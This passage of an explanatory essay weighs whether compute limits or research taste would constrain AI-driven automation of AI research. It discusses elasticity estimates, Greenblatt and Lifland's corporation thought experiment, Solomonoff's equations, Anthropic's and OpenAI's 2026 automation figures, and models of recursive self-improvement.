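| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |

If a company doubles its staff, effective research rises by 33% when the elasticity σ is 0.5 and by 46% when it is 2, so the value of σ hardly matters at that scale. It becomes decisive only when labour grows enormously or σ is close to zero. These figures assume that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If they do, the speed of progress is Y^λ, where Y is effective research, and at λ = 0.5 doubling the staff speeds up progress by only 15% to 21%.

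Besiroglu and colleagues estimated values of σ close to 1 for their computer vision models. However, their data end in 2021, and few of those models needed nearly as much computing power as companies now use. Clever people can make up for a lack of hardware much more easily when an experiment fits on a few chips.

### Two answers from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

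They estimate σ from how much companies changed their mix of researchers and computing power as relative prices changed. Computing power became much cheaper over this period while researchers' pay did not, so companies had good reason to use more computing power per researcher. If computing power can easily replace researchers, and vice versa, a small change in relative prices should cause a large shift in the mix. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, the mix should stay the same whatever the prices. For example, if pay doubles relative to the price of computing power and companies respond by using four times as much computing power per researcher, σ is 2.

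In the baseline model, where K is the computing power used for research, Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power strong substitutes. If the two are weighted equally, ten times as many researchers would produce about 4.6 times as much effective research with the same computing power.

The alternative model replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. The reason is that a change that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, so a company whose models grow tenfold needs roughly ten times the computing power for each useful test. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run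 more experiments.

The same events can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that pay stays constant, the price of computing power falls to a tenth, the largest models need 100 times as much computing power, and a company gives each researcher 100 times as much for experiments. In the baseline model, people become ten times more expensive relative to computing power, and the company uses 100 times as much computing power per person. This is strong substitution, with a σ of 2. In the alternative model, a full-size experiment needs 100 times the computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments, so the company has not replaced experiments with people even though experiments have become much more expensive, and σ is zero.

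Some statistical evidence supports the alternative model. Including the size of a company's largest models changed the estimate completely, which should not happen if raw computing power were the right input. The history of scaling laws also suggests that scale matters, since Kaplan's team gave the wrong advice about model size partly because it had experimented on small models.

But the data for the alternative model are poor. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research. A press report said OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. In effect, this assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They warn that the model's estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot. The staff count also includes people who do no research.

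Companies may have bought more computing power mainly because they discovered that larger models worked better and investors gave them the money. In the baseline model, those purchases would wrongly count as replacing people with machines. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such problems by using local wages, and got similar results. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make people and computing power weak complements.

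That difference matters less than it sounds. At a σ of 0.89, with labour and computing power weighted equally, ten times the labour gives about 2.9 times the effective research, and the upper limit is more than 300 times. A company would run out of people to hire long before it reached that limit. Hiring would be pointless only if σ were near zero, which depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at full size. The true value is probably between zero and 0.89, since some results carry over to larger models and others don't.

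In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still described Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive and said it was unclear whether the need for experiments grows with the size of training runs. The paper suggests that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. This would be the best test, but it would be expensive, so the paper also suggests asking managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

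The survey of managers would be cheap and useful, but it could settle only part of the question. If managers said that twice the researchers would make no difference, σ would have to be near zero. But distinguishing a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2 would require them to know whether doubling their staff would speed up progress by 33% or 46%, and it is hard to believe that anyone can guess so precisely. Asking about a tenfold increase as well would help, although few managers have seen one without more computing power.

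### The slow company and the fast one

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who write about the future of AI, tried to get around the lack of data with a thought experiment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), they compare three imaginary companies that use the same total computing power but have very different amounts of labour. The H100 in the table is a chip that many companies use to train AI.

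| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | What a leading company could hire if it grew quickly | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

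NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose researchers are AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one. SlowCorp has less time and fewer staff than NormalCorp, and none of its staff have above-median ability.

Most people expect SlowCorp to do badly. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole week of progress in at most a tenth of a year. He argues that anyone who agrees should also expect AutomatedCorp to do far better than NormalCorp, because the increase in labour from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the decrease from NormalCorp to SlowCorp. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks that cutting labour would slow progress severely, but that adding it would barely help, has to explain why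 today's companies happen to have just the right amount.

These guesses are more modest than they look, because the companies differ so much in labour. SlowCorp has about 16 person-years, NormalCorp has 4,000 and AutomatedCorp has 10 million. Greenblatt therefore expects 250 times the labour to give ten times the progress, and a further 2,500-fold increase in labour to give a further 20-fold increase in progress. Ignoring differences in labour quality, both correspond to a λ of about 0.4. A commenter on *Slow corporations* says 0.4 is about the harshest penalty for parallel work they have heard of, and believes it comes from studies of software engineering.

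Today's companies might have roughly the right amount of labour because they choose how much to hire. A sensible company hires until another dollar spent on staff brings no more progress than another dollar spent on chips. If staff and chips are complements, a large cut in either will then slow the company a lot, while a large increase in either will help only a little. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water will produce very little, but a hundred times the usual water won't produce much more than normal. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, a company that lost all but 1/250 of its labour would become about 125 times slower, while one with 2,500 times as much labour would less than double its speed.

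Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference. They point out that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years after AlexNet, and neither people nor machines became useless. They also note that companies can't get staff who think much faster by paying more, so they don't entirely choose how much labour they have.

In the discussion of *Slow corporations*, one reader argued that the number of experiments near full size limits progress, and that this number did not grow ten-million-fold, because the models grew too. This is the same idea as Whitfill and Wu's alternative model. The reply was that a company short of computing power could aim for a smaller final model, perhaps a thousand times smaller, and run many more experiments near that size. This would give up the equivalent of about four years of improvement in methods, but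 could be worthwhile if research then went many times faster.

The critic's best point was to ask whether anyone could have developed learning from human feedback, the use of software tools or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model a hundredth the size of GPT-3. A model that small cannot learn these skills, so an experiment on it would reveal nothing, however many researchers analysed the results. This is a convincing objection to the idea that researchers can replace computing power without limit, but it applies only below some minimum model size. Once models are large enough to show the ability being studied, extra researchers can again learn more from the same machines.

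Another reader thought the comparison with SlowCorp was unfair because companies have adapted their methods to the resources they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and nobody today knows how to use so many. A company that had always worked this way would have automated much more of its testing and would do considerably better, though the reader could not picture such a world well enough to guess how much better. This weakens the intuition that having little labour is crippling, and therefore the conclusion that having a huge amount would be transformative. AutomatedCorp has only one chip per researcher, but the reader thought it would probably have enough labour to adapt its methods.

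### More researchers or better ones

Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as identical in both their formula and their estimates. Real researchers differ, and good ones can save computing power. More labour can replace experiments, they note, if people choose and design them more carefully. But a thousand people with poor judgement may only produce a longer list of things to try.

In remarks to Patel that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Slow corporations*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that deciding which ideas to pursue is harder than coming up with them. Many people have long lists of ideas, he said, but a change that helps a small model can harm a large one, and nobody knows for certain whether a trend will continue. He also said that researchers spend a surprising amount of their time working out why something failed.

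Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which five would work at full size, and enough computing power to test ten. If it picks at random, it will find half a good idea on average. If its judgement is good enough that one in five of its picks works, it will find two on average. Picking at random would take 40 tests to do as well, so in this example better judgement has the same effect as four times the computing power. Hiring more people who pick at random would not help, because the team already has more ideas than it can test.

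In the formula, taste therefore belongs with K rather than L. Suppose a company has ten times the labour, the same computing power and a σ of 0.5. Its effective research is 1.8, and doubling its staff raises this to 1.9. If its researchers instead learn to get the same results from half the experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn would call twice the experimental taste, effective research rises to 3.3. When people and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, good judgement becomes more valuable and extra staff become less so. This is another reason companies with limited supplies of chips might pay a great deal for a few researchers.

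Taste cannot replace computing power indefinitely. In the example, even a team with perfect judgement could find only the five ideas that work, ten times as many as a team picking at random would find. Judgement also comes partly from experience, so a laboratory that can run very few large experiments has trouble teaching it. Sholto Douglas said that companies have to keep training large models partly because they can't learn some things any other way.

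A larger field can still help by supplying better researchers. If the same fraction of newcomers are exceptional, ten times as many researchers will include ten times as many with excellent judgement. There would not be enough computing power for all of them to test their ideas, but companies could give it to those with the best records and have the others analyse results or write software. Hiring would then help mostly by giving companies more people to choose from. This works only if companies can recognise good judgement, and researchers who have never had many chips have had little chance to show it.

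## Can AI systems supply the research talent that is missing?

AI systems now supply a lot of engineering skill and routine research labour to the companies that build them, but much less research taste. In late 2026 people at OpenAI and Anthropic still chose most of the problems and judged the results. In one independent test, AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors) achieved at most 15% of the improvement reported in a single human paper. It is unclear whether AI systems help enough to make progress accelerate by itself.

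### Solomonoff's two equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, complained that too few people were working on a general theory of problem solving, which he considered the critical bottleneck. He thought finding one could take from 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. After that he expected machines to do useful work on improving themselves and to read almost any English text within five or ten years, and to match people in fields such as computer science a few years later. He thought companies could then make enough copies of the machines to equal the community of computer scientists, which he put at several thousand creative people.

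He used two equations to estimate what would happen next:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. At R = 0.1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the original community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

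The two equations form a loop. Machine researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing lets the same budget buy more machine researchers. A community twice as large halves the cost of computing in two years instead of four. At R = 0.1, the community doubles in a little over five years, is ten times its original size after almost ten years, and becomes infinite after about eleven. Solomonoff took the infinite result as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely.

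He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling, because the fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. This assumption is probably the first to fail, and it fails even if all the researchers are human. The second equation implies that a fixed number of people can keep halving the cost at a steady rate, but Bloom and colleagues found that the steady doubling of chip density eventually needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

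The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Solomonoff suspected that machines would do even better, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas much more fully than two scientists can by talking. Economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, and copies of one AI model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they learned from the same data.

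In Solomonoff's timetable, people have to find the general theory before machines can join them, so machines arrive too late to help with the hardest part. But companies have built systems that read English and help with AI research before anyone has found the kind of theory he wanted. If an important idea is still missing, these systems could in principle help to find it.

### How much of the work does Claude do?

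Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, is one of the broadest published measures of how much AI research the company's own systems do. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

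By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Anthropic built the index by dividing its work on models into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had taken over the work in each. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings for each category. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

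Weighting by staff time is a sensible way to measure labour, but it does not capture research taste. A few senior people might make a decision in one afternoon to abandon an approach, which determines what a hundred colleagues do for the next year. The index would count that decision as an afternoon's work. Claude could therefore lead most of Anthropic's work by this measure while people still made nearly all of the most important choices.

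The number of agents is even harder to interpret, because an agent that watches a training run overnight counts the same as one that designs an experiment. How much faster the research goes is a more useful measure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

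This is a small gain for 30,000 agents, but it makes sense if they speed up only part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the time people needed to review it became the constraint. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% as long as before. Even instant coding could only halve the time.

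Researchers disagree widely about how much faster staff would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, took this to mean staff working about 40 times as fast, and guessed that about five times would be enough. Anthropic's figure implies a λ (the returns to research effort) of about 0.19, and Redwood's implies about 0.43. Neither side has much data.

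Companies sometimes base important judgements about automation on very little evidence. In February, Anthropic claimed that its model could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June they had done less work than the humans.

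But the intern needed a lot of supervision. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, so the claim may well be accurate, but it is little evidence about whether AI can replace the people giving the directions.

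In November, OpenAI published a sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated how often agents succeeded on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

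The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did worst, at 25%, on code for running finished models. Some engineering is therefore still hard for them, while they are good at some of the analysis that researchers used to do themselves.

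OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. If the staff answer is right, 60 people with agents are about as useful as 100 without them, so adding agents is worth about as much as increasing staff by two thirds. That would be a large contribution, but much less than one might expect from 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday.

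The two answers also suggest that a given percentage of computing power is worth somewhat more than the same percentage of staff, if losing 30% of the computing power would hurt about as much as losing 40% of the staff. In a model with fixed exponents, the exponent for computing power would be about 1.4 times the one for labour, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk made the exponent for labour four times the one for computing power. The questions were hypothetical, and people may not like to offer up their colleagues, but the answers come from researchers who use both inputs every day.

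The evidence that agents can replace hired engineers is stronger. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Mid-career engineers were expensive and hard to find only a few years ago. If a company can now get much of the same help by running more copies of a model, a shortage of engineers is unlikely to hold back the leading laboratories for long.

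### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central, though AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

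People tend to remember their own contributions better than anyone else's, so these answers may understate what AI contributed. But OpenAI sells Codex and would benefit from crediting it with the ideas, so the company's report that people had most of them is more believable. Some researchers said the agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed careful checking. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

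An independent test by Epoch AI found a similar weakness. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a new training technique as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

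This is a better test of discovery than counting lines of code, but it may be too hard on the agents. Owen and Bye compared them with a human team that had already succeeded. Most human teams that try to improve a training method probably don't produce anything as good, and they rarely publish their failures. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to several groups of human researchers who had not read the paper. The test also covers only one technique, and another might have given quite different results.

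A much larger experiment let agents choose more of their own work. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Between August and November, almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and reran experiments to check the results. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers.

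Two AI judges then compared 202 of the studies with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. On average, they gave the agents 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the people 7.00. The people scored slightly higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04). AI judges may prefer the way AI systems write, which could explain part of the agents' lead in rigour. The human papers' lead in novelty is more telling because such a bias would have worked against them, though the difference was small.

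People chose the general directions and set the budgets. Within those limits, the agents often picked familiar subjects or small variations on existing tests, much as Koch and Peterson found human researchers do when benchmarks reward it. People also had to decide which of the finished studies deserved attention. People who can do this become more valuable if agents can write a thousand competent papers in a few months and only ten are worth reading.

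### Excellent students or Einsteins?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that this weakness comes from how companies train and test their models. In *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls being an excellent student who could predict exam questions, then discovering during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher. He could solve problems others had set, but found it hard to question what he had learned or to invent anything that wasn't in a book. He concludes that Newton and Einstein were not just better versions of good students.

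Wolf thinks current models are like the obedient student he once was, because companies test them on hard questions with known answers and train them to be helpful. A scientific revolution begins when somebody asks whether everyone else is wrong, as Copernicus did about the earth and the sun. Wolf told Fortune (2025) that in science "asking the question is the hard part", and that the answer is often quite obvious afterwards.

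Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the university in Zurich, but Einstein was sixteen, about two years younger than most candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. He also cites the work of Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who turned CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, into a gene-editing tool. A Lithuanian group led by Virginijus Šikšnys independently reached similar results at about the same time, so even an idea that wins a Nobel Prize may not depend on one exceptional person.

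The mathematical results of 2026 might seem to refute Wolf. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, a list of news reports, includes the mathematician Gil Kalai's account of papers that OpenAI released on 24 November. The papers claim to disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get between two corners of a many-sided shape, and to settle the sunflower conjecture, a problem about collections of sets. If they are correct, AI has done mathematics that many very able people had tried and failed to do.

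Kalai has worked on the Hirsch problem for decades, so his interest in the papers is some reason to take them seriously, but his reporting a proof doesn't mean he has checked it. The papers were only a few days old, and their results are best treated as claims until other mathematicians have checked them. The same list mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude's help, which needs at least as much caution because people have announced many false proofs of it.

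Even correct proofs would not show that Wolf was wrong. He predicted in 2025 that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said that this would not count as a revolution. In mathematics, he wanted a system to find connections between unrelated fields and propose a fruitful new area of research. People had posed the Hirsch and sunflower problems long before any AI worked on them. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, made a related complaint when he called the AI proofs that technology companies have produced "toxic waste" because they come without understanding.

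Wolf set this standard before the results appeared, so he did not raise it in response to them. But AI research may not need what he is asking for. Many of the field's advances answered existing questions. The transformer's designers wanted better and faster translation, and Hoffmann's team at DeepMind wanted to know how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. An excellent student with enough computers might have answered either question.

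So Wolf's argument is a serious objection to relying on AI systems if human-level AI requires a new conception of intelligence, as McCarthy thought. It is much less serious if the field needs only a few more advances like the transformer. Epoch AI's test is more relevant in that case, because the agents had to come up with a better method rather than a new question, and they still did badly.

### Can the improvement feed itself?

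Even modest help could matter a great deal if it compounds, as Solomonoff expected. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the help would have to be for research to accelerate by itself. They distinguish this from automating research, because AI systems could do all the research and progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the systems improved.

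Their basic model has two loops. In the first, existing methods make it easier or harder to discover new ones. In the second, better methods produce more capable AI, which then helps to discover further methods. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes. To get the strength of the second loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply its two links together. Progress accelerates without extra people or computing power if

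(existing methods → new methods) + (better methods → AI capability) × (AI capability → new methods) > 1

As an invented example, if the first link is 0.6 and the other two are 0.5 each, the total is 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.85, and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as useful for research, the last link rises to 1 and the total to 1.1. Progress then speeds up, at least until one of the links weakens. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a lack of taste could weaken a link, because AI may help with only some parts of research. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also do so, though Whitfill and Wu's evidence on this is inconclusive.

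Cunningham and colleagues then try to measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%. A ten-point rise would make research 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point and four times as productive at 15%.

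The estimate suggests that AI progress still depends on growth in people and computing power, though Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If engineering is no longer what holds research back, as the problem with code review suggests, the effect on research as a whole is probably smaller.

### More copies or more abilities

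Tadepalli objects that in many such models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. They also imply that a company could make up for an AI system's limitations by running more copies of it.

His own model avoids this by dividing research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. More efficiency has the same effect as hiring, because a company can run more automated researchers on the same chips. But the tasks that only people can do still limit the total. If L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then even with unlimited computing power to run AI, research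 capacity cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about six times what the humans could do alone. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is more than 360 times. If the 26% of work that Claude leads at Anthropic counts as the share AI can do, the limit is only 2.2 times, however many agents the company runs.

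Greater capability is not enough by itself either, because if AI learned to do more tasks but did not become more efficient, the company would have to spread the same computing power over all of them. Progress can accelerate by itself only if doubling the total research effort so far at least doubles both efficiency and the limit set by human-only tasks. Tadepalli estimates that such a doubling would produce 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold, and 3.45 doublings of the limit. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of an explosion in AI progress.

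If Tadepalli is right, the main obstacle is how many AI researchers a company can afford to run, rather than what they can do. This is close to the workforce view, with AI systems as the workforce. But his estimate of their capability relies on the strong assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. He uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

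By Tadepalli's method, the share of work that only people can do should have fallen by about 70% between February and August 2026. In Anthropic's index, the share of the company's work that Claude did not lead fell by only about a quarter, from over 99% to 74%. Using that slower rate in his formula would reduce the result for capability from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low to pass the test.

This is a rough check, because it uses two readings from one company. The 26% could be too low, because the staff may not have delegated everything that Claude could do, or too high, because Claude still needed supervision for the work it led. Task length is a particularly poor guide to research taste. A good researcher might see in a minute that an experiment is not worth running, while an agent that can work alone for a week might run it anyway.

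Tadepalli acknowledges that his model treats AI that is much better than people at choosing research directions only as more efficient at that task. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. AI that chooses much better directions could therefore speed up research more than he estimates, but even a very large number of automated researchers might add little if there are too few chips to test their ideas.
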